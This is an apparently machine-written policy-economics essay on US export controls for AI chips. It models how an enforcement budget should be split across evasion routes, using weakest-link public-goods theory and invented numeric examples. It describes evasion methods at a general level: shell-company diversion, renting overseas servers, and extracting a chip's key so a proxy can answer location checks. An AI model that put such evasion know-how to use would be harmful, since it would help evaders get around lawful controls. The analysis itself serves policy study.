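# Chip tamper resistance and export-control enforcement as complements: dividing spending when evaders take the cheapest route

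## How AI chips are controlled and how the controls are evaded

US export controls require companies to get a government license before sending the most powerful AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China and certain other countries. AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that the rules cover, and factories abroad make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), an overview written for Congress, the US government wants both to keep advanced chips out of China and to slow China's efforts to make its own.

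The rules date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces US export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The 2022 rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for Chinese buyers with slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, in the A800's case). BIS restricted those with a second rule in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. BIS restricted the H20 as well in the spring of 2025, then approved its sale that summer on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

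US export controls on AI chips depend mostly on total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate at which a chip can multiply and add, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, BIS reviews applications to export chips to China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applications for stronger chips face a presumption of denial. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, lists a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, 36,000 for its newer B200, and 20,919 for AMD's MI325X, which is 81 below the limit.

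Factories outside the United States make the chips, so the rules cover foreign-made chips that contain American components or were made with American tools or software, as well as goods leaving American ports. Since October 2023 the rules have depended on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going, so a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for some uses wherever it operates. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, when it also added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

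BIS had only 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, 247 of them in its enforcement arm, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Its staff cover all civilian products with military uses, not only chips. BIS decides on licenses together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that exporters may not freely supply. Its officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine before a sale or still has the goods afterward. Its special agents investigate suspected violations.

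BIS finds smuggling through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and end-use checks, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He does not expect these methods to stop all smuggling; the aim is to break up the large rings. Enforcement is harder because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it and put it on the Entity List.

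### Six ways around the controls

An evader is a buyer, or someone acting for one, who seeks AI computing power that the controls deny. An evasion route is one complete way of getting it. Some of the routes below involve no crime, but they count because they still deliver that computing power.

- Diverting chips that have no safeguards. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a forbidden user or country. In a case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. An ordinary chip works as well there as anywhere.

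- Diverting governed chips and defeating their safeguards. A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports or limits where or how it is used. The evader has the same smuggling to do and then a second job, which is to silence, deceive or break the mechanism. Once the chip is in a country that American inspectors cannot enter, there is no need to hide the work.

- Defeating safeguards on chips lawfully held. Here the chip sits exactly where its license places it, and the owner wants more from it than the license allows, for instance to link more chips together for training than a built-in cap permits. No smuggler is involved. The owner does have to conceal the tampering if inspectors can visit, though the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

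- Renting overseas servers. A Chinese company can pay for time on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data center without a single chip entering China. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026); since November 2026 a new rule has restricted large-scale rentals.

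- Buying licensed weaker chips. This is the lawful purchase of whatever BIS currently allows, which was the H20 in the summer of 2025 and has included the stronger H200 since January 2026. A license policy is not yet a delivery, however. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

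- Buying Chinese-made chips. The main example is Huawei's Ascend series. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips breaks US rules, on the ground that Huawei developed them in violation of the controls, but it has little hold over a sale between two Chinese companies. The route is also less purely Chinese than the label suggests: Huawei used other design firms as fronts to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce Ascend chips.

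### Reporting, limiting and protecting

Two of those routes depend on mechanisms inside the chip. Discussions of "chip security" tend to conflate three functions. One mechanism reports where a chip is, another limits what its owner can do with it, and tamper resistance protects either of them from attack.

Reporting mostly means location verification, which is checking that an exported chip is where its buyer says it is. An inspector can do this by visiting the data center. In the version built into the chip, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the signal was sent must come from within 1,500 kilometers. An evader can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves little, because network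 congestion can also cause delays.

A reporting mechanism does not stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. An evader can disconnect the chip from outside networks and keep using it, and the government learns only that the chip has stopped reporting. BIS, which has 247 enforcement positions, then has to follow up.

CNAS describes two limiting mechanisms that act on the chip itself. A bandwidth cap allows fast communication only within a group of a certain size, so that an owner cannot join thousands of chips into one machine for training a leading model. Offline licensing gives the chip an allowance of computation and slows it or switches it off when the allowance runs out, until the owner renews the license. Licensing needs no constant connection, and it would also limit smuggled chips, because a smuggler could not renew the license.

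Tamper resistance is how much money, time and skill it takes to defeat such a mechanism. In the timing check, the server must verify that the reply comes from the right chip, usually by means of a secret key stored in it. If an evader can extract the key, a cheap computer left behind in Malaysia can answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the measured delay will not reveal that the chip has moved. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes tamper-evident devices, on which an attack leaves an indelible mark, from tamper-proof ones, which are meant to withstand the attack. Tamper evidence may be enough where someone can inspect the chip from time to time, but it is almost useless on a chip that has disappeared. The two routes through governed chips therefore need different grades of protection, and the smuggled chip needs the more expensive one.

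Some of the necessary components already exist. In January 2024 CNAS found that leading AI chips already had much of the required functionality, such as a way to prove to an outside party what software they are running, and that some companies already sold hardware with features they could unlock by license. It also found that commercial versions were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap. The estimate came from advocates of the technology, who themselves called the security work the main difficulty.

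Location verification is closer to deployment than use limits for export control or the hardened chips that would protect them, both of which remain proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that companies could add the timing check soon and fairly cheaply, through software alone. No statute requires them to. The Chip Security Act would, but it was still a bill at the end of October 2026. The US government already uses a cruder kind of reporting. Reuters revealed in August 2025, in a story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. These devices track a shipment but can't control what the chips do after they arrive.

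### What raises the cost of each route, and who pays

| Route | Safeguard that makes it costlier | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips without safeguards | End-use checks, investigations, shipment trackers, license requirements for transit countries | Taxpayer; exporters for their own checks on buyers | In use |
| Diverting governed chips | Location verification or use limits, with strong tamper resistance | Chipmaker, possibly with public research money | Mostly proposed |
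| Defeating safeguards on chips lawfully held | Use limits, tamper-evident hardware, inspections | Chipmaker for the hardware; taxpayer for inspectors | Mostly proposed |
| Renting overseas servers | Checks on who the customers are and who owns them | Cloud company and chip seller | In force since November 2026 |
| Buying licensed weaker chips | Performance ceilings and license conditions | Chipmaker | In force |
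| Buying Chinese-made chips | Controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced memory and foreign foundries | Toolmakers, memory makers and foundries; taxpayer for enforcement | In force |

The payment column simplifies the question of who would pay for hardened chips, since CNAS has proposed both private and public funding. In January 2024 it proposed that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers easier access to export markets if they built the security features, to encourage the research without public spending. By that December it was also recommending direct federal funding through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Promising market access has a drawback too, because the government would have to allow exports that it might otherwise have blocked.

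The rules for licensed chips deliberately put the burden on the seller. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before the chips leave. The buyer must screen its remote users. The US government also charges a 25% fee, which President Trump announced in December 2025 as a condition of the H200 sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

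Export controls have reduced sales by the companies that supply China's chip factories. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures omit sales through third countries, and the drop from 2021 to 2022 came largely before the controls existed, so the controls explain only part of the decline.

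A government can thus raise the cost of some routes by writing a rule and leaving companies to bear most of the expense, but for others it has to hire agents and send inspectors. An evader needs only one route that works. The cheapest route at a given moment, counting all costs and risks, is the binding route, and an evader already using it is unaffected when another becomes more expensive. Tamper resistance makes two of the six routes harder, and both involve chips that mostly have not been built yet. But the binding route can change, and some safeguards may make others work better. If a government has one more dollar to spend on keeping AI computing power from evaders, which route should it target?

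## Theory: why the cheapest evasion route limits what chip hardening is worth

In a simple model, an evader wants a fixed amount of AI computing power and can get all of it through any one of several routes. The cost of each route includes the price of the chips or servers, the middlemen's fees, and the money value of delay and of the risk of seizure or prison. To be comparable, these costs must be stated for the same amount of computing power, for example per H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. If customs officers seize one smuggled chip in ten, a smuggler who pays $25,000 a chip spends about $27,800 for each one that arrives. Enforcement can therefore raise the cost of smuggling even when most shipments get through.

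An evader who knows what each route costs takes the cheapest one. If the routes cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the evader pays min(c₁, …, cₙ). Suppose renting overseas servers costs 5 and defeating the safeguards on a chip costs 30. If a government spends enough on hardware to raise the cost of tampering to 60, the evader still pays 5.

The costs of the steps within a single route, such as smuggling a governed chip and then defeating its mechanism, add up. Some steps cost the same however many chips the evader has. If finding a way around the protection on every chip of a given design costs $10 million, it adds $1,000 per chip for an evader with 10,000 chips and $100,000 per chip for an evader with 100. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, Burga suggests that certified mechanisms should take time or money to defeat in proportion to the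 number of chips, which would deny large evaders the lower cost per chip.

In the model, all evaders use the cheapest route because they face the same costs and that route has room for all of them. But the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese actors buy large volumes of advanced chips lawfully, use chips through the cloud and run smuggling networks. Either assumption may be false, in which case spending to block a costlier route can be worth something.

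### Why the safeguards are complements

Suppose that smuggling and tampering each cost the evader 10. If the government raises the cost of only one of them to 11, the evader uses the other and still pays 10. If it raises both to 11, the evader pays 11. Strengthening either safeguard therefore raises the cost of evasion only if the other is strengthened too.

When evaders take the cheapest route, chip hardening and cloud checks are complements, meaning that each can raise the return on the other. The same holds with any number of routes, because making one route more expensive never adds less to the evader's lowest cost, and sometimes adds more, when the other routes cost more. Spending on cloud checks can therefore make chip hardening worth buying, but chip hardening adds nothing to the value of cloud checks until using the cloud costs evaders as much as tampering.

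The costs of steps within one route, by contrast, add up. If an evader has to pay 10 for smuggling and another 20 for defeating the chip's mechanism, raising the cost of either step by 1 raises the total from 30 to 31, whatever the other step costs. The government can then spend all its money on whichever step's cost is cheaper to raise. How to divide a budget between two safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether they belong to the same route or to rival routes.

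### Raising the cheapest routes together

Suppose that spending raises each route's cost in a straight line. Route i costs the evader aᵢ before the government spends anything, and each million dollars adds kᵢ. After the government has spent sᵢ on it, the route costs

cᵢ = aᵢ + kᵢsᵢ

The government has a budget B and wants the evader's bill, the lowest of these costs, to be as high as possible.

The best division of the enforcement budget makes the evader's cheapest route as expensive as possible. In that division, every route that receives money ends at the same cost, L, and every route that receives none already costs at least L. If a funded route cost more than the cheapest one, the enforcer could move a little of its money to the cheapest route, or divide it among the cheapest if several tie. This would raise the evader's cost, and the route that lost money would still cost more than the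 cheapest, so the original division could not have been the best.

Bringing route i up to L means setting aᵢ + kᵢsᵢ = L, so the route needs sᵢ = (L − aᵢ)/kᵢ. These amounts have to add up to the budget:

B = L × Σ(1/kᵢ) − Σ(aᵢ/kᵢ)

Here Σ stands for the sum over the routes that receive money. Rearranging gives the rule:

L = (B + Σ aᵢ/kᵢ) / Σ(1/kᵢ)

To find which routes belong in the sum, we rank them by starting cost and calculate L using only the cheapest. If L is higher than the next route's starting cost, we add that route and recalculate. We stop when the next route's starting cost is higher than L. The procedure is like pouring water into a tub with an uneven floor, where the deepest part fills first.

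Making route i one unit costlier for evaders takes 1/kᵢ million dollars. Raising L by one unit costs the sum of these amounts over all the routes in play, so each new route makes further increases in L more expensive. Each route in play receives a share of every further dollar in proportion to its 1/kᵢ. The largest share therefore goes to the route where a dollar raises evaders' costs least, which is the reverse of the usual advice to spend where a dollar does most.

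The order in which routes should start to receive spending depends only on what each route costs evaders before any spending. However cheap it is to harden chips, hardening should get no money until L, the cost of the cheapest route, has risen to what tampering already costs.

### An example with invented numbers

In this made-up example, renting cloud servers costs the evader 5, and the cost rises by 1 for every $10 million the government spends on policing rentals. Smuggling costs 10, rising by 1 for every $20 million spent on policing it. Tampering with chips the evader already holds costs 30, rising by 1 for every $15 million spent on hardening chips.

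With $100 million, the government first spends $50 million to raise evaders' cost of using the cloud route to 10, the same as smuggling. Raising both costs together then takes $30 million per unit, so the remaining $50 million brings them to 11.7. The formula gives the same result: (100 + 50 + 200) / (10 + 20) = 11.7. Tampering costs evaders 30, so hardware gets nothing from this budget. It gets money only after the government has spent $250 million against the cloud route and $400 million against smuggling, which brings both to 30.

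| Budget | Cloud | Smuggling | Hardware | Evader pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| $100m | $67m | $33m | 0 | 11.7 |
| $300m | $133m | $167m | 0 | 18.3 |
| $650m | $250m | $400m | 0 | 30 |
| $1bn | $328m | $556m | $117m | 37.8 |

(Amounts are rounded.)

Other ways of dividing $100 million do worse. If it all goes to hardware or all to smuggling, the evader rents servers and pays 5. Splitting it evenly among the three routes raises the evader's cost to 8.3. Spending it all on the cloud route raises the cost to 10, but the last $50 million has no effect because the evader switches to smuggling.

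At $1 billion, a government could make the opposite mistake by refusing to spend on hardware. It could not raise the evader's cost above 30, and it would waste $350 million trying. The minimum-cost argument is therefore about when to harden chips, and does not count against hardening in general. In this example, hardware spending becomes indispensable at $650 million.

How much the result depends on each invented number is easy to check by changing one at a time.

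| Change | Budget at which hardware gets its first dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $650m |
| Hardening costs $1m a unit instead of $15m | $650m |
| Cloud checks cost the government $1m a unit instead of $10m | $425m |
| Tampering costs 15 at the start instead of 30 | $200m |
| Chinese-made chips are available at 20 and the government cannot make them costlier | Never |

Making hardware hardening fifteen times cheaper does not change the budget at which it first deserves money, though at a budget of $1 billion it raises L slightly, from 37.8 to 41.3. Shifting the cost of cloud checks to the cloud companies does change that threshold, even though it has no effect on the hardware itself. The starting cost of tampering matters most of the three. If engineers found that chips were half as hard to defeat as this example assumes, hardening would first deserve money at less than a third of the budget.

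The row on Chinese-made chips shows that a route the government cannot affect caps what it can make the evader pay, however large its budget. If that route costs the evader 20, the government needs $350 million to raise the cost of the cloud and smuggling routes to 20, and any spending beyond that is wasted. The government can also set a ceiling itself through licensed sales. If it licensed weaker chips that gave the evader the same computing power at a cost of 8, spending $30 million on the cloud route would be enough to reach that ceiling. The remaining $70 million of a $100 million budget would achieve nothing until the government changed its license policy.

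The linear relationship between spending and the cost of each route is a simplification. If the cost rises along some other curve, the best division still brings the funded routes to a common level, though the formula for L changes. A large upfront outlay matters more than the shape of the curve. If chips became harder to defeat only after $200 million of design work, spending on hardware would be worthwhile only with a total budget above $850 million. Between $650 million and $850 million, extra money would bring no benefit.

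### How much to spend

The rule determines how to divide a budget, but not how large the budget should be. An evader will pay no more than the computing power is worth to it. If that limit is 40 for an evader in the example, the government can make every route too expensive for it with $1.1 billion and has no reason to spend more against it. Spending less raises the price this evader pays but stops only evaders with lower limits.

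*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that tamper protection may need to be unusually reliable, because covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. In the minimum-cost model, those advantages raise the evader's limit equally for every route. If the limit were 60 instead of 40, the government would need to spend another $900 million, a third of it on hardware. High stakes are therefore a reason to harden chips further only if the cost of the other routes rises to match.

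*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, studied systems such as computer networks, whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people. In one of his cases, reliability depends on the smallest effort. The group then does best when everyone makes the same effort, up to the point where the total benefit of one more unit of effort from each person equals the total cost.

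Raising L by one unit costs more as more routes tie for cheapest. In the example, it costs $10 million while the cloud route alone is cheapest, $30 million once smuggling is equally cheap, and $45 million once the hardware route is too. A government that values one more unit of evader cost at $35 million should therefore stop spending at $650 million, even if it has more, and never buy chip hardening. If it values the unit at $50 million, it should keep spending and buy hardening. The case for hardening depends on how much the extra cost to evaders is worth, which the order of the routes doesn't determine.

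### Weakest links and weakest targets

The economist Jack Hirshleifer brought the weakest link into the theory of public goods in 1983. A public good, such as national defense, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that it could also be the smallest contribution. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells his example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so any extra height elsewhere is wasted.

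Varian compares the weakest link with two other cases. One is total effort, where reliability depends on the sum of efforts, as when several people build one wall. The other is best shot, where it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. Rival evasion routes match the weakest link, and the steps inside a single route match total effort. Varian's result for total effort is the same as the one above: at the optimum, the party that can add effort at the lowest cost makes all the effort.

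Varian also models an attacker who spends money to make the system fail. The chance of failure depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and the outcome depends on how each side's cost compares with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker does just enough to keep it there. These outcomes are more extreme than in a model where each dollar of defense slightly raises the evader's costs. If a rich state badly wants chips and guarding a route is expensive, the government enforcing export controls could end up spending its maximum indefinitely.

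Varian's attacker faces a single barrier. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) described an attacker who looks for the least protected of many computers, as a sender of spam might. In this weakest-target game, unlike the weakest-link game, only the least protected computer is harmed. Each owner therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, so the owners keep raising their protection to stay ahead of one another. For almost all the values that the researchers considered, the owners together spend more than is good for the group.

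Under chip controls, the evader chooses like the attacker in the weakest-target game, but the harm is shared, as on Anarchia. A cloud company that checks its customers well is no safer if a competitor rents the same computing power to the evader. Companies therefore have little incentive to stay ahead of the laxest competitor, and are more likely to do too little than to overspend.

In the weakest-target game, a planner in charge of all the computers would deliberately leave one unprotected as a decoy, or honeypot, and give the others barely more protection. Export-control officials could similarly leave one route cheapest because they can watch it. That could make sense if computing power that an evader rents under observation does much less harm than chips it owns, but the evader would still get some computing power.

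Grossklags and colleagues also let each owner buy insurance, meaning anything, such as backups, that reduces the damage from an attack instead of its likelihood. In their weakest-link game, a planner compares the prices of protection and insurance and buys only the cheaper, or neither if both cost more than the expected loss. For a government, the comparable choice would be between making evasion costlier and reducing the harm that an evader's AI systems could do. In the example, the price of adding a unit of evader cost rises from $10 million to $45 million as routes join, so reducing harm looks better with each additional route. The result is only suggestive, because their defenders are separate players with identical costs who all choose at once and face a fixed chance of attack, while a government is one planner facing an evader who responds to what it does.

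### Rules for companies

Since companies bear much of the cost of controlling the cloud and resale routes, a government has to make them do enough. Varian compared two legal rules. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for preventing a failure pays for the damage, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, only those who fall short of a court's standard of care pay. In the total-effort case, strict liability works well when it falls on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. In the weakest-link case, strict liability generally doesn't work well but a negligence rule does, because each party has a reason to meet the standard as long as the others do.

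No party has a reason to go beyond the standard, so the standard sets the level of protection for the whole system. For cloud companies, this favors detailed rules on what to check over heavy penalties for any provider found to have served a forbidden customer. The rules also have to cover every provider because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) points out, a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among other providers or jurisdictions. The cost of the cloud route is therefore the cost of getting past the laxest provider.

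### Why the least strict country can set the level for all

Countries are in a similar position when they control the same goods. Hirshleifer (1985), correcting a diagram in his original *From weakest-link to best-shot* paper, traced how two parties respond to each other. Each has a maximum it would contribute, however much the other did. Below that maximum, each matches the other, since contributing less would leave both worse off and contributing more would be wasted. Both end up contributing the lower of the two maximums.

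In a version of Varian's model with invented numbers, the chance that the controls hold is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the lower of two countries' efforts and each unit of effort costs a country 1. The strict country values success at 20 and the lax one at 2. Each country wants to add effort until the gain from one more unit falls to its cost, which happens at an x of 3.0 for the strict country and 0.7 for the lax one. They end up at 0.7, where the controls hold half the time. The strict country alone would have chosen a 95% chance, and the best level counting both countries' costs and benefits is 91%.

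The strict country cannot move the outcome from 50% to 91% by doing more itself, but it could pay the lax country to help. The move would gain the strict country about 6.5 and leave the lax country about 0.9 worse off, so the strict country could cover that loss and still gain. In the model, help for a reluctant ally's customs service can be worth more than another inspector at home. Acting first is less useful. Varian found that when parties move one after another, they reliably reach the lower of the two maximums instead of getting stuck below it. An early American rule can bring allies up to the level they are willing to accept, but no further.

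Export controls become less reliable as more countries have to enforce them. Varian showed that this happens in weakest-link systems because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. Grossklags and colleagues also pointed out that a small chance of any one player dropping out can be enough to make everyone else stop protecting the system. If each country independently has a 5% chance of not enforcing the controls, the chance that at least one does not is 23% with five countries, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50.

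Some of the evidence on cooperation is more encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play these games in sequence and found strong support for the prediction that they free ride least in the weakest-link version, where nobody can benefit from another's effort without matching it. But players in a laboratory know what the game is worth to the others, and governments often do not. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best of the possible outcomes is inefficient. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) is more hopeful about institutions. It describes self-enforcing arrangements between countries that leave the participants better off, for goods where the lowest contribution counts most but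 does not alone determine the outcome.

Brooks objected that few real situations are strictly weakest-link problems. A nervous inhabitant of Anarchia can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side facing his neighbor, and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. In the Second World War, Atlantic convoys left ships with engine trouble behind instead of slowing down for them. The recent license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries resemble Brooks's inner wall, because they put a barrier in front of countries that might be weak points in export control.

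On Brooks's square island, two owners need four lengths of dyke if they cooperate, but five if they protect themselves separately, because they must also build a wall between them. For chips, the extra length corresponds to license applications, delays and lost sales in countries where most buyers are honest. The United States can impose such license requirements because American companies design most of the chips. It has less control over goods that foreign companies make, such as the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, though US rules reach some foreign equipment through its American parts. The least strict country therefore sets the level of protection only for routes that stricter countries cannot close from outside.

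Hirshleifer's correction also includes a softer formula, in which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the strict weakest link as the extreme case in a wider "weaker-link" family. If chip controls belong elsewhere in that family, a dollar spent blocking a costlier route still has some value, though less than a dollar spent blocking the cheapest.

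### The argument as applied to AI chips

A short search found no formal version of this argument for AI chips, although one may exist. The nearest formal work may be a game-theoretic analysis of compute governance by the research organization RAND. Ansari cites it for ways to recognize AI workloads and check cloud customers, rather than for how to divide a budget among evasion routes.

Several writers have made all or part of this argument informally. Ansari noted that the chip controls assume officials can detect diversion through third countries and can stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by combining weaker chips, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argued for the Carnegie Endowment that a policy of keeping frontier AI from China would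 eventually have to include some restriction on cloud access. Tan's point is the displacement half of the argument. The rule on remote access followed six months later.

CNAS wrote in a 2024 report that on-chip mechanisms would need support from a system for tracking who owns the chips and, where required, from inspections to check for tampering. These safeguards mostly act together on one route, so they complement each other differently from cloud checks and hardware. Tamper-evident hardware needs inspectors to look for the evidence, and they learn little from a chip on which an attack leaves no trace.

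CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls inside chips could substitute for enforcement by institutions. In the minimum-cost model, they cannot when the evader has a cheaper route that avoids the chip's controls altogether. They can replace some enforcement within a route, because the costs of its steps add up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that even an imperfect location check could help BIS decide where to look, so spending on chips would also make smuggling riskier. A model that assigns each dollar to one route omits this effect.

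Burga came closest to the model. He called one exception in the since-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule "the weakest link" in the control regime. The exception let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. Each of a smuggler's shell companies could have used that allowance.

He proposed to lower the limit to 200 chips for companies in countries with a high risk of diversion, and to keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. This would barely have raised a smuggler's set-up costs. A smuggler would have needed 50 shell companies instead of six to get 10,000 chips. At, say, $5,000 per company, that comes to $25 a chip instead of $3, for a chip worth about $25,000. The lower limit could have raised the cost of smuggling substantially only by making smugglers easier to catch, since 50 new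 companies that all order chips are harder to hide than six.

The design of the proposal fits the model better than the size of the limit does. A rule that only required security features on some chips would have left smugglers free to buy the others. Burga's version would have made chips without the features harder to get in quantity and given chipmakers a reason to build the features, so two routes would have become more expensive at once. It would also have cost the government little, because chipmakers would have had to prove that their mechanisms worked. But it did nothing about rented servers, so it would not have affected an evader for whom these were already the cheapest option.

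## Theory: when chip hardening pays although another route is cheaper

The minimum-cost argument implies that the government should spend nothing on chip hardening until every cheaper route has become as expensive for the evader as tampering. It conveniently assumes that the cheapest route always works and has unlimited capacity, and that the government knows which route will be cheapest when hardened chips reach the market. Real routes violate these assumptions to some degree, so hardening can be worth buying earlier. It may also bring benefits unrelated to evaders' costs. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and costs are per unit of computing power unless otherwise stated.

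### Smuggling a governed chip and then breaking it

The costs of the steps in a route add up. If smuggling a governed chip costs 10 and breaking it (defeating its mechanism) costs 20, the evader pays 30. Suppose the cheapest rival route costs 34. The government can raise the cost of the governed chip by 4 by policing smugglers, hardening the chip, or both. Raising it further gains nothing, because the evader would switch to the rival route. Enforcement and hardening are therefore substitutes on this route.

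The same evader could smuggle a chip without safeguards and skip the second step. As long as such chips are available at 10, nobody will pay 30 for a governed one, even if its protection is weak. But these older chips wear out, and buyers bid up the price of those that remain. If the cost of smuggling one rises by 4 a year, governed chips become the cheaper choice after five years. If the government had doubled the cost of breaking governed chips to 40, the switch would come after ten years. The extra hardening would have no effect for the first five years, but by the tenth the evader would be paying 50 instead of 30.

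Progress in chip design can make evaders switch sooner to breaking governed chips. Suppose a smuggler charges 10 to move any chip and breaking a governed chip costs 20, but a new governed chip does the work of four old ungoverned ones. The evader then pays 30 for four units of computing power, or 7.5 each, against 10 for an old chip. Even if old chips are plentiful, it will break governed chips from the start unless breaking costs more than 30 a chip.

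Adding the two costs also assumes that both steps succeed. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) studies attackers whose attempts may fail, and defenders who can raise the cost of an attempt but not change its odds. An attacker who must succeed at every step does best to start with one that is likely to fail and costs little, to avoid wasting money on the rest. Suppose that smuggling costs 10 and fails one time in ten, while breaking the chip costs 20 and fails one time in two. An evader who smuggles first expects to spend 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. One who tries to break the chip first expects to spend 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and can do so by experimenting on chips bought lawfully in a third country. In that order, each extra unit of breaking cost adds a full unit to the expected cost, while each extra unit of smuggling cost adds only half a unit.

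### When the cheapest route fails or fills up

Azaiez and Bier also considered an attacker who needs only one of several targets and moves on to the next when an attempt fails. If a dollar raises the attacker's cost equally at every target, the best defense nearly follows the rule in the previous section. But they noted that if a dollar raises it more at some targets than at others, a moderately attractive target that is cheap to protect may be worth funding before the most attractive one. This could not happen in the strict model, because the evader never needed a second route.

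In the previous section, the cloud route cost the evader 5, smuggling 10 and tampering 30. If the first two routes each fail half the time, the evader expects to spend 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 17.5. Raising the cost of tampering by one unit adds 0.25 to that total, while raising the cost of the cloud route by one unit adds 1. If each unit costs the government $1 million through hardening and $10 million through cloud checks, a dollar spent on hardening raises the evader's expected cost two and a half times as much as a dollar spent on cloud checks. In the strict model, hardening at the same price received no money until the budget reached $650 million. But if the first two routes each fail only one time in ten, a dollar spent on hardening adds a tenth as much as a dollar spent on cloud checks.

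Routes also get more expensive with use, because a smuggling ring has a limited number of trusted resellers and overseas data centers have limited computing power to rent. Suppose the cloud route starts at 5 and rises by 1 with each further unit, smuggling starts at 10 and rises by 2, and tampering starts at 30 and rises by 1. An evader spreads its purchases so that the last unit costs the same on every route it uses.

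| Evader wants | Rents | Smuggles | Gets by tampering | Cost of last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 units | 31 | 13 | 6 | 36 |
| 50 units, tampering starts at 40 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

The small evader never uses a hardened chip. When a route becomes slightly more expensive, the large evader's total cost rises in proportion to the amount it gets through that route. At the previous section's prices, $1 million of government spending adds about 3.1 to that total if spent on cloud checks, 0.65 if spent on policing smugglers and 0.4 if spent on hardening. Hardening still adds the least per dollar, but it is no longer worthless, and it would add more than policing smugglers if its price fell from $15 million a unit to about $9 million.

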